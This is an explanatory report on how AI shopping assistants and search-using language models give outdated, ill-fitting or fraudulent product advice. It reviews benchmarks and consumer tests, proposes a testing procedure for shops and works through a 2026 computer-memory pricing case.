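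Many of the remaining errors came from models that never opened a page. For example, Luna searched PayPal's site to check whether Alex Chriss was still its chief executive, received 18 results and opened none. It confirmed that he was, although Enrique Lores had taken over five months earlier. Across the models tested on the stored results, 6.4% of answers based only on search excerpts were stale, compared with 1.3% of answers for which the model opened and cited a page.

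Harder questions could explain part of that gap, but a further experiment suggests that reading the page matters in itself. Gemma 4 31B endorsed an outdated claim about a player's club in 14 of 50 cases when it had to find the right page among the search results. It made no mistakes when Walters and colleagues put the same page directly into its input. The much smaller Qwen3-8B still made 8 mistakes with the page in its input, half as many as when it had to find the page itself.

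Two of their findings suggest simple safeguards. Repeating the full question after each opened page corrected 41 of 157 failed checks in which the model had to find one outdated line among several true ones. Checking citations would also expose most stale answers. When the team asked direct questions and requested a source, 27 of the 33 citations for stale answers pointed to pages that contradicted the answer, compared with 6 of the 694 citations for current answers.

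At the other extreme, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) generated 800 puzzles in English and Chinese for *EvoBrowseComp*, with answers that depend on facts from 2026. Each puzzle requires at least five linked pieces of reasoning. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 46.2% with web tools and 9.0% without them. People with a browser and two hours per puzzle solved 22%.

Results on Seal-0, the 111 hardest SealQA questions, are difficult to compare between studies. Pham and colleagues reported 43.2% for GPT-5 with ChatGPT's search. *Glasseek* (2026) lists only 28.0% for the later GPT-5.2, and 50.0% for its own 9-billion-weight model trained to search. *Seer* (2026) improved a much larger Qwen3.5 agent from 31.5% to 40.5% by predicting the results of several possible search steps before running one. The agent's training and tools evidently matter as much as the model's size or release date. The questions have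 also been public since 2025, so newer models may have seen some of the answers.

A question about the price of a named watch resembles the simple factual questions in the Walters test. A request for the best watch for a particular phone and budget is closer to TREK, because the model has to find several facts and rule out pages that almost fit.

### Finding the step that failed

To find out whether a wrong answer came from the search or the reasoning, Hu and colleagues rerun each failed question with different pages. They rely on gold evidence, the pages that a test's creators have confirmed contain the correct answer.

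A program first checks whether the original search found the gold pages. If it didn't, another model looks for the same information elsewhere in the results. If the information is missing, that model judges whether the search queries were sensible. The tested model then answers again from the gold pages alone. If it succeeds, it tries once more with the other retrieved pages added.

| Result of the check | Fault | Example for a shopping adviser |
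|---|---|---|
| Evidence missing, poor query | Query | It searched only for last year's watch |
| Evidence missing, sensible query | Search tool | Old reviews outranked the launch announcement |
| Wrong with gold pages alone | Interpretation | It misread a table of battery lives |
| Right with gold pages alone, wrong with others added | Distraction | It took the answer from an old buying guide |

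The program tests the reasoning even if the search also failed, so one question can have two faults. For GPT-5.4, 88.9% of the failures involved a fault after retrieval and 27.8% involved a fault in the query or the search tool. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 100% and 23.1%. Most of the faults after retrieval were distraction, though interpretation errors became more common on the harder questions. Two human reviewers agreed closely with the program's labels.

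Together with the paper's significance tests, these percentages imply only 18 failures for GPT-5.4 and 26 for Gemini. The paper describes only one attempt with each set of pages, so chance may have decided some of the labels. The balance could differ for shopping, where a newly launched product may have only a few pages and the adviser may search for the wrong names.

SealQA supports the finding that retrieval is only part of the problem. Even when Pham and colleagues gave the models only the page containing the answer, GPT-4.1 got 48.0% of the questions right and DeepSeek-R1 got 49.2%. People also struggled. Five graduate researchers averaged 38.8% on 50 of the questions using Google, and 50.4% when given five links per question, one of which contained the answer.

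Search also made some models worse. DeepSeek-R1's score on the 254 SealQA questions fell from 22.4% to 11.0% when the team added Google results to its input. The loss came from questions whose answers never change, where its score fell from 32.9% to 15.2%. On questions with fast-changing answers, its score rose slightly, from 6.2% to 7.8%.

### Answer keys that expire

Like a model, a test of current knowledge goes out of date. If a fact changes and nobody updates the answer key, the test marks the new, correct answer wrong. Vu and colleagues therefore recorded a next review date for each FreshQA answer and left out facts likely to change more than once a week. SealQA also includes review dates.

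TREK inherited its answers from the three older tests. Hu and colleagues checked these answers by hand and found that changing facts had caused 86% of the errors. In most of these cases the answer had changed, and in the rest the gold page no longer supported it.

Faulty answer keys and grading may have had a large effect on the main scores. GPT-5.4 missed 43 of the 144 questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro missed 51, but the failure analysis seems to cover only 18 and 26 of those misses, leaving out 25 for each model. The researchers excluded misses caused by such faults. If that explains all 25, GPT-5.4's true failure rate was about half of what its 70.1% score suggests.

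One possible reason is that, for the FreshQA and SealQA questions, the models were instructed to treat "current" as the end of a stated year. An answer that was correct when recorded in May 2025 could have been wrong by that December.

Wang and colleagues avoid the problem by using software to generate new questions from the live web, so they can replace the whole set when it gets old. Some of the generated questions are faulty. In a sample of 400 puzzles, 87.8% passed every human check. Prices and launch dates are easier to verify than five-step puzzles, and a shop can refresh those answers from its own database before each test.

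### One outdated page among the results

A distractor is a retrieved document that supports a wrong answer because it is outdated, irrelevant or unreliable. In *HOH*, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) measured the damage done by outdated distractors. They compared monthly copies of Wikipedia, found facts that had changed, and turned them into 96,124 questions, each with an old and a new answer. For example, Russell Westbrook's basketball team changed from the Los Angeles Clippers to the Denver Nuggets in 2024.

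Three models received the current date, the date of every passage and an instruction to prefer the newest information. The table shows how often they gave a fully correct answer when the input contained the right passage and one other. "By relevance" means the passage that best matched the question came first.

| Model | Other passage merely similar in topic | Outdated, by relevance | Outdated, newest first | Outdated, newest last |
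|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.2% | 83.0% | 90.1% | 75.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90.3% | 68.1% | 71.3% | 63.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 79.8% | 55.6% | 42.1% | 70.0% |

A single outdated passage did far more harm than text that was only similar in topic. Even adding six similar passages lowered Llama 3.1 70B's score by less than a point. The best order of passages depended on the model. Both Llama models did better with the newest passage first, while Qwen did much better with it last. In the FreshQA experiments, the order hardly affected GPT-4. The models tested in HoH date from 2024, so these results don't show which order will work better with a current model, and both are worth trying.

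Favoring newer documents in search made outdated results less common, but current ones too. Without any preference for recent documents, the top five results included an outdated document for 88% of questions and a current one for 87%. When Ouyang and colleagues ranked older documents lower, those shares fell to 50% and 70%. For a shop, that would mean seeing fewer old pages but missing the right one more often.

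The models often gave a confident wrong answer when a search returned an outdated passage and no current one, but were more likely to respond that they didn't know when it returned neither. The old documents in this test were earlier versions of the same Wikipedia articles, so they looked almost identical to the current ones. Old buying guides vary more, which could make them easier or harder to recognise as outdated.

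### Why the newest page can be wrong

In HoH and in LongSeal, a version of SealQA with the pages supplied, nearly all the distractors are older than the gold page. A model can therefore do well by always choosing the newest page. Hu and colleagues built a controlled version of TREK in which that shortcut fails. The models had no web access and received the gold pages with up to 20 distractors of four kinds:

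- Outdated pages were correct when someone wrote them. A 2025 review that calls the Pixel Watch 4 Google's newest watch would be one.
- Off-point pages answer a slightly different question and are often newer than the gold page. A shopper might ask for the best Android watch and the page might name the best one for iPhones.
- Republished pages contain old claims under a new date.
- Fabricated pages are copies of gold pages in which a language model has changed the answer.

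The total number of distractors stayed about the same from one condition to the next, while the mixture changed.

| Pages supplied | GPT-5.4-mini | Qwen3.8-27B | GLM-4.7-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold pages only | 70.8% | 70.1% | 64.2% |
| Gold and outdated pages | 64.6% | 63.9% | 56.8% |
| Off-point pages included | 55.6% | 61.8% | 51.4% |
| Republished and fabricated pages included | 43.1% | 43.1% | 34.8% |
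| The same pages, source addresses hidden | 34.0% | 34.7% | 28.6% |

GPT-5.4-mini's score fell by only 6 points with outdated pages, but by 15 when half of the distractors were off-point. HoH's similar passages had done little harm, probably because they offered no competing answer. TREK selected its off-point pages because they did offer one.

Adding more outdated pages didn't clearly lower accuracy. GPT-5.4-mini scored between 57.8% and 62.5% on the 64 SealQA questions whether it received 5, 10, 15 or 20 outdated pages, and the position of the gold page made no clear difference. With only 64 questions, the test could have missed a moderate effect. Older models were more sensitive. In LongSeal, with the gold page first, GPT-4o-mini scored 24.0% with 12 distractors and 3.9% with 30.

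The last two rows of the table describe a severe test. Usually, half of the distractors were republished or fabricated, and several fabricated pages could repeat the same false answer. The instructions told the models to use the documents' dates to find the latest relevant value, which would have favoured republished pages. When source addresses were visible, the false pages came from invented sites such as totally-real-news.info, whose names were a more obvious clue than most real sites provide. Hiding the addresses removed that clue but also removed the names of trustworthy publishers. Two people checked 30 of the questions and could still identify the right answer in every case.

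To test how much the models relied on such labels, the team swapped them between pages without changing the text. Accuracy fell by 7.3 points when outdated pages exchanged dates with the gold pages, and by 23.6 points when false pages exchanged source addresses with them. Using a date or an address to judge a page is sensible, but the models seldom detected when the page's content gave reason to distrust its label.

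Suppose a search for Google's newest watch returns three pages. The first is Google's announcement of the Pixel Watch 5, dated 12 August 2026. The second is a shop's page from October advertising a discount on the Pixel Watch 4. The third is a buying guide dated 30 November that still calls the Pixel Watch 4 Google's latest, because its owner has changed only the date since 2025. Relying on the page with the latest date gives the wrong answer, and so does a majority vote if the model misreads the discount as news of a launch. The adviser has to work out which page addresses the question and when somebody last checked the claim.

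### Reranking, filtering and extraction

Hu and colleagues tried three ways of sorting out the pages before the model answers. None of them needs extra training.

Reranking gives each page a score and keeps the ten highest. The score is

score = relevance × 2^(−(d/365)²)

where d is the number of days between the page's date and the end of the year in question. If the three pages below are equally relevant and the year is 2026, their date factors are:

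| Page | d | Date factor |
|---|---|---|
| Honest review from 12 August 2025 | 506 | 0.26 |
| Google's announcement from 12 August 2026 | 141 | 0.90 |
| Old buying guide with the date 30 November 2026 | 31 | 0.995 |

The formula handles the honest review well, but it ranks the re-dated guide above the announcement. It also can't detect that a page answers a slightly different question if the wording is close. HoH points to the same weakness in ordinary reranking by relevance, which slightly increased the number of both current and outdated passages in the top five.

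In filtering, the model reads all the pages and lists the ones worth keeping. It must drop pages that miss part of the question, seem untrustworthy or give a value that a later page replaces. The model then answers from the remaining pages in a separate request.

In structured extraction, the model copies the most useful passage from each page and records the answer that passage supports. It then compares these records and chooses an answer.

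The table compares the methods using outdated and off-point pages, and again with republished and fabricated pages included and source addresses visible.

| Method | GPT-5.4-mini, outdated and off-point | GPT-5.4-mini, false pages included | GLM-4.7-Flash, outdated and off-point | GLM-4.7-Flash, false pages included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 55.6% | 43.1% | 51.4% | 34.8% |
| Reranking | 54.9% | 40.3% | 53.2% | 30.8% |
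| Filtering | 52.8% | 57.6% | 55.9% | 19.8% |
| Structured extraction | 56.9% | 35.4% | 44.1% | 31.2% |

Filtering was the only method that helped much against false pages. It raised GPT-5.4-mini's score by 14.5 points and Qwen3.8-27B's by 15.9. The models could evidently recognise many bad pages when asked to judge them, but used that ability much less when asked only for the answer. With outdated and off-point pages, filtering lowered both models' scores by about 3 points, so it isn't worth adding everywhere.

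Filtering slightly helped the weaker GLM-4.7-Flash with outdated and off-point pages, but it lowered the model's score from 34.8% to 19.8% when false pages were present. The paper's appendix gives 41.4% for the same test, though its results for the separate groups of questions fit the lower figure much better. Most of the damage was on the SealQA questions, where the score fell from 16.7% to 1.6%. The researchers don't explain the drop, but one likely cause is that the model sometimes discarded the gold page, which left nothing in the second step to correct the mistake.

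The disappointing results for structured extraction may be partly due to its design. The published instructions call for the passage, the answer it supports and its relation to the question, but not the page's date or address. If the second step had neither, it couldn't use the clues that helped the models most. That would explain why GPT-5.4-mini scored about the same with this method whether the addresses were visible (35.4%) or hidden (34.7%). A shop that extracts facts from pages should keep the date and address in every record.

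Before adding a filter, a shop can run it on questions with known gold pages and count how often it discards one. The shop can also use ordinary software to give priority to the retailer's own feed for prices and the maker's announcement for launch dates. The model then has to weigh conflicting pages only for matters of judgement, such as whether a reviewer found the watch comfortable.

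## Testing shopping advice in use

A shop that tests its search tool, filter and model separately still won't know how often customers get good advice. To find out, someone has to ask the finished assistant shopping questions and check its answers. Several companies, consumer organisations and research teams did this in 2025 and 2026. Their headline error rates vary from 4% to 86%, mostly because each team counted something different.

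### What the 86% measured

Product.ai, a startup that checks product claims against evidence, published the best-known of these tests in September 2026. It asked the free and paid versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity 220 questions about laptops, televisions, mattresses, sunscreen, robot vacuums and other products, repeating each question five times. According to The News International's *Can you trust AI chatbots with your holiday shopping?* (2026), the test produced 8,794 answers, and 86% of the questions led to a repeatable factual conflict. Cawley (2026) restated this result as an error rate in the headline *Study: AI Shopping Assistants Are Wrong 86% of the Time*.

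But the 86% is a share of questions, not answers. Each question had about 40 answers, five from each of eight versions. If all five answers from one version price a laptop at $799 and the other 35 correctly price it at $699, the question still counts as a conflict.

Small error rates add up quickly under this rule. Suppose each version has an independent 15% chance of getting a fact wrong, and one wrong version is enough for a conflict. For a question that involves one fact, the chance of a conflict is

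1 − 0.85⁸ = 73%

With two facts, the chance is 1 − 0.85¹⁶, or 93%. Assistants that are right 85% of the time could therefore easily produce conflicts on 86% of questions. Product.ai found the same accuracy for prices, which matched the current listing in 85% of the 913 answers where it could verify them. The arithmetic would also help explain why questions comparing two products produced conflicts 97% of the time and simple factual questions only 75%, since a comparison involves more facts.

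Product.ai's headline figure for prices, a median error of $300, covers only the wrong prices, of which there were about 137. Across all 913 prices, the median error was zero. Cawley quotes the researchers as seeing almost no middle ground between exactly right and badly wrong. If the wrong prices had simply changed since a model's training, many of the errors would probably be small, so this pattern suggests that the assistants often confused one size or version of a product with another. A big sale could also produce a large error, and only a price history would show which was the cause.

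The study's definition of a conflict covers contradictory prices, old products presented as current, and specifications on which the assistants disagreed. The published total includes stale answers but doesn't count them separately. Comparing assistants can also miss a stale answer. If all eight versions named the Vivoactive 5 as Garmin's newest watch, only a dated record of Garmin's launches would expose the mistake. Dakota Nunley of Product.ai advises shoppers to check several assistants or the manufacturer's website, and the website is much better for catching stale facts.

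Vikati and Ong found that Google's AI Mode and ChatGPT agreed on only 47% of identical product queries. A disagreement doesn't always involve an error, since two assistants can recommend different laptops and both give good advice.

Product.ai also reported how often each assistant made a "costly" error. The rate was 56% for free Gemini and 54% for paid Gemini, 44% for free Claude and 21% for paid Claude, 17% for paid ChatGPT, and 14% for paid Perplexity. Neither news report defines a costly error, so these rates are more useful for comparing the assistants than for predicting what a shopper would lose. The gap between the two Claude versions is a good reason for a shop to test the version its customers get.

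The company has an interest in the result because it sells the kind of checking that the study recommends. It also publishes surveys of shoppers. Business Journal Daily describes one in which 86% of shoppers who use AI verify its recommendation elsewhere before buying. This figure is unrelated to the 86% of questions with conflicts.

### Finding a product that fits

*ShoppingComp* (Tou, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tests assistants on harder tasks than quoting a price. A team at ByteDance worked with 35 experts to write 145 tasks, of which 97 are requests for products and 48 test whether the assistant notices a danger. In one request, a customer wants a monitor for a PlayStation 5, a gaming PC and a MacBook, to go on a desk only 60 cm deep in a room with strong afternoon sun. Experts and annotators turned each request into a list of requirements, then looked for products that met all of them.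 For one request about a gaming mouse, they found 34 candidates but could confirm only three.

The assistant has to name every product that fits. Its precision is the share of its suggestions that are on the confirmed list, and its recall is the share of the confirmed list that it found. The main score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The table gives averages over five runs. The last column uses a separate check of how many requirements each suggested product met.

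| | Precision | Recall | F1 | Requirements met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 38.5% | 24.6% | 30.0% | 68.2% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 21.2% | 24.4% | 22.7% | 62.4% |
| GPT-5.2 with search | 13.5% | 26.0% | 17.8% | 52.1% |
| GPT-5.2 without search | 12.1% | 16.0% | 13.7% | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro with search | 15.3% | 16.4% | 15.8% | 57.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro without search | 15.2% | 11.0% | 12.8% | – |

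GPT-5.2 found slightly more of the confirmed products than the experts did, but it scored only 17.8% because it also suggested many products that failed a requirement. The score therefore doesn't mean that it was wrong 82% of the time. A shopper who sees three suggestions cares mainly about precision, and the experts' precision was nearly three times as high. The tasks were hard even for the experts, whose F1 was 30%. The team had also removed questions that most of the tested systems answered correctly, so the scores aren't a good measure of how the systems handle everyday requests.

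Search helped GPT-5.2 find more products but hardly made its suggestions more accurate. The paper's main text puts the models' recall without search at 1% to 3%, but its detailed results range from 5.7% to 16.0%.

The test can't measure how out of date an assistant's market knowledge is, because Tou and colleagues fixed the date. They told the models to pick products released before September 2025 and told the model that judged the suggestions to assume it was 12 August 2025. This keeps the answer key valid, but an assistant gets no credit for knowing about later launches. The models tested are also about a year old now, so current ones may well score higher.

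The score also depends on which model does the judging. GPT-5's suggestions met 48.7% of the requirements when Gemini 2.5 Pro checked them and 36.6% when DeepSeek-V3.2 did. Both judges ranked the tested models in the same order, so a shop can use such a judge to compare two versions of its adviser but should be wary of the absolute score.

*AgenticShop* (Kim, Heo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether assistants can recommend products that suit a particular person. For shoppers who had written at least 100 Amazon reviews, GPT-5 mini turned each person's purchases and reviews into a description of them. It also wrote a checklist covering brand, price, reviews, function, appearance, and matters such as the seller and delivery. The assistants received the description, usually with a request, and were scored on the share of checklist items their recommended products met.

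ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet 4 did best among the assistants with search. They met 35% to 38% of the checklist items when the shopper wanted a particular product, and 21% to 30% when the shopper named only a type of product. Given an exact product title, Claude found something of the right brand and type 86% of the time, but its recommendations still met only 38% of the checklist items.

About 25% of ChatGPT's links and 56% of Perplexity's failed, usually because the page was invalid. Kim and colleagues treat invalid pages as invented, and some clearly were, such as those with Amazon product numbers that don't exist. But shops also remove old listings, so a dead link may once have led to a real page. An archived copy would show that the page had existed.

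The assistants also did poorly on price. About 70% of the failures on price items came from products over the shopper's budget. Kim and colleagues suggest this happened because prices change often and because the assistants failed to add up extra costs such as shipping. A fresher price feed would fix only the first problem, and the test doesn't show how much each contributed.

Neither research team checked whether the recommended products were any good, but consumer organisations with laboratories can. *Can you trust AI to recommend products?*, from the Australian consumer organisation CHOICE, compared suggestions from ChatGPT and Meta AI with CHOICE's own product tests. It found suggested products that had performed poorly or that CHOICE considered unsafe. A shop without a laboratory could make a similar comparison using published test results.

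### Consumer questions and fake shops

In September 2025 the British consumer organisation Which? asked six AI tools 40 questions. Its experts marked the answers for accuracy, relevance, clarity, usefulness and ethical responsibility, then combined the marks into a score out of 100. Perplexity scored highest with 71, ChatGPT scored 64, and Meta AI scored lowest with 55.

The questions covered money, law, health, travel and consumer rights, not products, so the scores can't be used to choose an assistant for shopping advice. But some of the errors would also affect shopping advice. When a question mentioned a £25,000 annual allowance for a tax-free savings account, ChatGPT and Copilot didn't point out that the limit was £20,000. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, used a three-year-old Reddit thread to advise on when to book flights.

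Which? used a method worth copying. It ran its tests on a virtual machine, a simulated computer that the testers could reset before every run so that earlier questions couldn't affect later answers. But it asked each question only once, as the total of 228 answers shows, so a one-point lead over the next tool could easily be chance.

A chatbot can also recommend the right product but send the buyer to a scam website. *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) summarises a test by the company Podqi that The Verge first reported in November 2026. Podqi asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity where to buy 151 brands, whether the brands shipped abroad and what their regional websites were. It then checked the answers for risky sites, including sites that impersonated real retailers, took over the names of defunct ones or sold counterfeits.

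Perplexity showed a risky site in 15% of its answers, ChatGPT in 8% and Gemini in 4%. Of the answers that showed one, 57% recommended it as a place to shop, 34% mentioned it without comment and 9% warned against it. Antipov (2026), in *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины*, gives the total as 6,795 answers, which matches 15 questions about each brand for each chatbot. If Podqi divided the answers equally among the chatbots, about 5% of all answers recommended a risky site.

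That average covers questions with different levels of risk. Questions about smaller brands or regional websites were more likely to lead to a risky site. A shopper who asks about a product's battery life may face much less risk than one who asks where to buy it.

Some of this fraud exploits outdated knowledge. Android Authority reports that scammers copied the website of Russell & Bromley after it stopped trading as an independent retailer, and that ChatGPT led some users to fake shops. A model whose training data predates that change has no basis for treating such a site as suspicious.

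Agents that can pay need a stricter test because a bad recommendation leads directly to a purchase. In *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time*, Manic (2026) reports on 6,156 simulated shopping trips by nine models. Overall, the models bought an obviously fake deal 37% of the time, but Claude Opus never did, so the average doesn't reliably predict how any one model will behave.

ConsumerAffairs (2026) reports that models recommended a company invented by the marketing agency Fractl in up to 100% of test runs. Although that maximum isn't typical, it shows that a confident recommendation isn't evidence that anyone has vetted the company. About half of the suggested brands also changed when the researchers asked the same question twice.

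### Which errors are stale answers?

The remedy depends on the type of error. A fresher data feed can correct a stale price, but it won't make an assistant keep to the buyer's budget or recognise a counterfeit shop. The table shows how far the main tests separate these errors.

| Test | Stale | Poor fit | Invented | Fraudulent seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product.ai | Mixed with other conflicts | Not measured | Mixed with other conflicts | Not measured |
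| Tou and colleagues | Not measured, date fixed in 2025 | Yes | Not separated | Not measured |
| Kim and colleagues | Not separated | Yes | Partly, through invalid links | Not measured |
| Which? | Not separated | Partly, for relevance and usefulness | Not separated | Not measured |
| Podqi | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured | Yes |

None of these tests reports how many of the wrong answers were once correct. Bonifield's smartwatch test looked for older products, but with only one shopper. It therefore remains unknown how often assistants in actual use give wrong shopping advice because their information is out of date.

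A tester can tell stale claims from invented ones by checking each wrong claim against older evidence, such as archived pages, price histories and past catalogues. If none of it supports the claim, the tester should be able to tell from the log of fetched pages whether the assistant invented the claim or misread a page. If every claim is true but the product fails one of the buyer's requirements, the error is in matching the product to the buyer. Testers need to check the seller separately for fraud, because a fake shop can list the right product at a plausible price.

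Recommending an older product counts as stale only when the assistant presents it as the newest or leaves out a successor the buyer would want to consider.

### Tests that reward old answers

Other tests besides TREK had expired answers. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) examined five widely used tests of factual accuracy and found that a considerable share of their questions had outdated answers. The study used mainly open models and no reasoning models, but the choice of models doesn't affect whether the answer keys are outdated.

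An invented example shows how much harm an outdated answer key can do. Suppose a test has 100 questions, and the key is out of date for 20 of them. Model A's answers match the key on 90 questions, including 18 of the 20 that changed. Model B gives the current answer to 95 questions, including 19 of those 20.

| | Score with the old key | Score with a current key |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 72% |
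| Model B | 76% | 95% |

A shop that relied on the old key would choose the wrong model. It might also conclude that search makes its adviser worse.

### How shoppers respond to wrong advice

Shops might hope that complaints and returns will reveal bad advice without a formal test, and surveys do suggest that shoppers react when they notice a mistake. FashionUnited reports that 58% of consumers trusted a brand or product less after an AI tool gave wrong information about it, and 16% abandoned the purchase. Home of Direct Commerce's *7 in 10 consumers give up on AI shopping tools* reports a much higher figure for reactions to a single bad recommendation, though giving up on a tool is different from giving up on a product. Survey answers may also differ from what people actually do.

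Nordqvist (2026), in *How inaccurate AI shopping advice can weaken customer trust*, describes a European study that showed consumers incorrect advice from an assistant. Seeing this advice made them feel much more strongly that the service had failed to meet their expectations. The results suggest that losing trust, more than the error itself, may determine whether people keep using the assistant or buy what it recommended.

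Other figures are harder to interpret. *AI is changing how consumers shop, but bad recommendations could cost brands* (Broderick, 2026) reports that consumers reject about six in ten products that AI assistants suggest, but people also reject sound suggestions because of taste or price. *Shoppers burned by bad AI recommendations* (Walk-Morris, 2026) covers a survey in which some shoppers regretted following AI advice.

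All these reactions depend on the shopper noticing the problem. Someone who buys a Vivoactive 5 without having heard of the Vivoactive 6 has a watch that works and sees no reason to complain. Customer feedback will therefore undercount stale recommendations in particular, so a shop has to look for them itself.

### A test for a shop's own adviser

The following procedure borrows from the designs above and adds what they lack, a way to recognise answers that used to be right.

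1. **Sample real questions.** Take them from customer conversations, remove personal details and keep the original wording, including vague questions. Don't drop the easy ones, as the ShoppingComp team did, or the result won't reflect ordinary use. Include products that have changed since the model's cutoff and a comparison group that hasn't. Smarter Sorting's *How We Tested 5 AI Shopping Assistants Across 2,500 Interactions* used a similar split, with 50 products from categories where regulation matters and 50 from categories where it matters less.

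2. **Record the truth with its date and place.** For each suitable product, note the full model number, price, currency, seller, delivery region, stock and time of the check, and save a copy of the page. The source matters too: PPC Land reports that AI Mode and ordinary Google search showed different prices for the same product 38.1% of the time. Also record earlier prices and the previous version of each product. Write down the buyer's requirements before anyone sees the assistant's answers.

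3. **Run each question with and without search.** Keep the model version, instructions and wording the same, start a fresh conversation each time, and do both runs close to the moment when someone recorded the truth. Check the log to confirm that the assistant really searched. If an answer is wrong only with search, rerun it with the correct page alone, as the TREK team did in its failure analysis, to see whether another page misled the model.

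4. **Repeat each question, but don't mistake repeats for new evidence.** Five runs show how much the answers vary. They add less certainty than five different questions would, because answers to the same question tend to be alike. If n is the number of answers, m the number of runs per question and c the correlation between answers to the same question, the answers are worth about

   n / (1 + (m − 1) × c)

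   independent ones. With 50 questions, five runs each and a correlation of 0.5, 250 answers are worth about 83. At an accuracy of 80%, the standard error is then 4.4 percentage points instead of 2.5. When money is short, it is better to add questions than runs.

5. **Score existence, price, stock and suitability separately.** A product exists if the maker has sold that exact model and the link leads to a genuine seller. A price counts as right if it matches the recorded price from the named seller, and stock if the customer could have bought the item there. Suitability is the share of the buyer's requirements that the product meets. Include a few products with no public price, as the BeSeenByAI audit did, and mark "no price found" as the right answer. If a model does the scoring, have two people independently check a sample.

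6. **Retire answers that have expired.** Give every answer a review date, as FreshQA does, and check prices and stock again on the day of the test. When a fact changes, update the key but keep the old value with its dates. The retired values then serve as a list of known stale answers, and software can recognise them automatically.

### A scoring example

In this invented example, a customer asks for a watch that costs under $300, works with an Android phone and lasts five days on a charge. On the day of the test, the shop sells the N5, launched in August, for $279, up from $249 in a sale that ended on 30 November. The shop's page still lists the previous model, the N4, at $229, but the last one sold on 3 December. The N4 cost $259 before August. The shop also sells the R2 for $199, which works only with iPhones and lasts two days.

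With search, the adviser gives five different answers:

| Run | Recommendation | Exists | Price right | In stock | Requirements met | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | N5 at $279 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 of 3 | None |
| 2 | N5 at $249 | Yes | No | Yes | 3 of 3 | Stale price |
| 3 | N4 at $229 | Yes | Yes | No | 3 of 3 | Stale stock |
| 4 | N5 Pro at $299 | No | – | – | – | Invented product |
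| 5 | R2 at $199 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1 of 3 | Poor fit |

Without search, it recommends the N4 at $259 all five times. The scores for price, stock and suitability leave out the run with the invented watch:

| Measure | With search | Without search |
|---|---|---|
| Product exists | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Price right | 3 of 4 | 0 of 5 |
| In stock | 3 of 4 | 0 of 5 |
| Requirements met | 10 of 12 | 15 of 15 |
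| Right on every count | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

With search, the adviser averages 78% on the first four measures, but only one answer in five would have served the customer. Without search, nobody could buy the watches it recommends, even though it is perfectly consistent, never invents a watch and meets every requirement.

The separate scores also help identify the repair each error needs. Rechecking the listing just before answering would have caught the old sale price and the sold-out N4. Checking model numbers against the maker's catalogue would have removed the N5 Pro. The adviser's facts about the R2 were all current, so the shop needs a step that compares each watch with the customer's requirements.

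## A worked case: buying computer memory in late 2026

Computer memory prices rose so much between mid-2025 and late 2026 that an adviser relying on the old prices would recommend the wrong computer. With a smaller increase, such as a watch going from $249 to $279, the adviser would quote the wrong price but often still recommend the right watch.

Suppose a buyer in the United States has $1,200 for a gaming PC on Monday, 30 November 2026, and asks what to get and whether to wait. Memory, or RAM, holds the data a computer is working on. It comes on small circuit boards called modules, usually sold in kits of two. DDR5 is the current type for desktop PCs, and DDR4 is the previous one. The number after the hyphen in a name like DDR5-6000 gives the speed.

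### What happened to memory prices

In August 2025, a 32 GB kit of DDR5-6000 cost $108 on average in the US. A year later it cost $572, according to Tom's Hardware's *Memory prices climb 500% in 12 months*. The headline exaggerates slightly, since this kit's price rose by about 430% and the steepest rise in the article's comparison was 485%. *RAM Prices in 2027* (Pritchard, 2026) reports that the average 32 GB DDR5 kit cost about $675 by 29 November 2026.

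The cheapest kits cost much less than the average. On 19 November, BottleneckPC's *Best RAM Deals November 2026* (2026) listed a Patriot Viper Venom DDR5-6000 kit at $487.99 on Amazon.

| 32 GB of DDR5 in the US | 2025 | August 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average price | $108 (August) | $572 | about $675 |
| Lowest price | $72 | $392 | $488 |

An adviser has to use the same measure for both dates. The average price is now about six times what it was last year, and the lowest price is nearly seven times what it was, but comparing last year's average with today's lowest price makes it look as if prices are only 4.5 times as high.

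BottleneckPC earns commission on sales and urges readers not to wait, so its advice on timing needs support from other sources. Its prices are easier to trust because it gives the date and type of seller for each. They are also consistent with *DDR5 RAM prices are brutal right now* (Clark, 2026), which found six 32 GB kits under $500 on 24 November.

According to the price tracker MemRadar (2026), DDR5 prices rose 361% in the year to 27 September 2026. The tracker compares the median price of the same products at both dates, so newly added products can't distort the result. Prices rose only 19% in the last six months of that period. The two figures cover slightly different sets of products, but together they imply that prices nearly quadrupled between September 2025 and March 2026. A model using the March price would therefore have underestimated the September 2026 price by about 16%, and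 one using the price from a year earlier by 78%.

The cause was demand from AI data centres. I-Connect007's *Higher DDR5 Profitability Intensifies Capacity Crowding, Strengthening HBM3e Pricing Momentum in 2026* dates the turn to the third quarter of 2025, when cloud companies installed more AI servers than expected and began to stock up on DDR5. The market research firm TrendForce estimates in *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) that memory will account for 47% of the largest cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027. Memory makers have moved production towards server memory, which leaves less for PCs.

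Shop prices may not yet reflect the rise in chip prices. According to BottleneckPC, the head of Team Group, which makes memory kits, said that the contract price of one common DDR5 chip, which large buyers negotiate with chip makers, rose from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026. A 32 GB kit needs sixteen of these chips, so at $48 each the chips alone would cost $768, far more than the cheapest finished kit. BottleneckPC infers that shops are still selling kits made from older, cheaper chips. If so, kit prices could rise even without further increases in chip prices.

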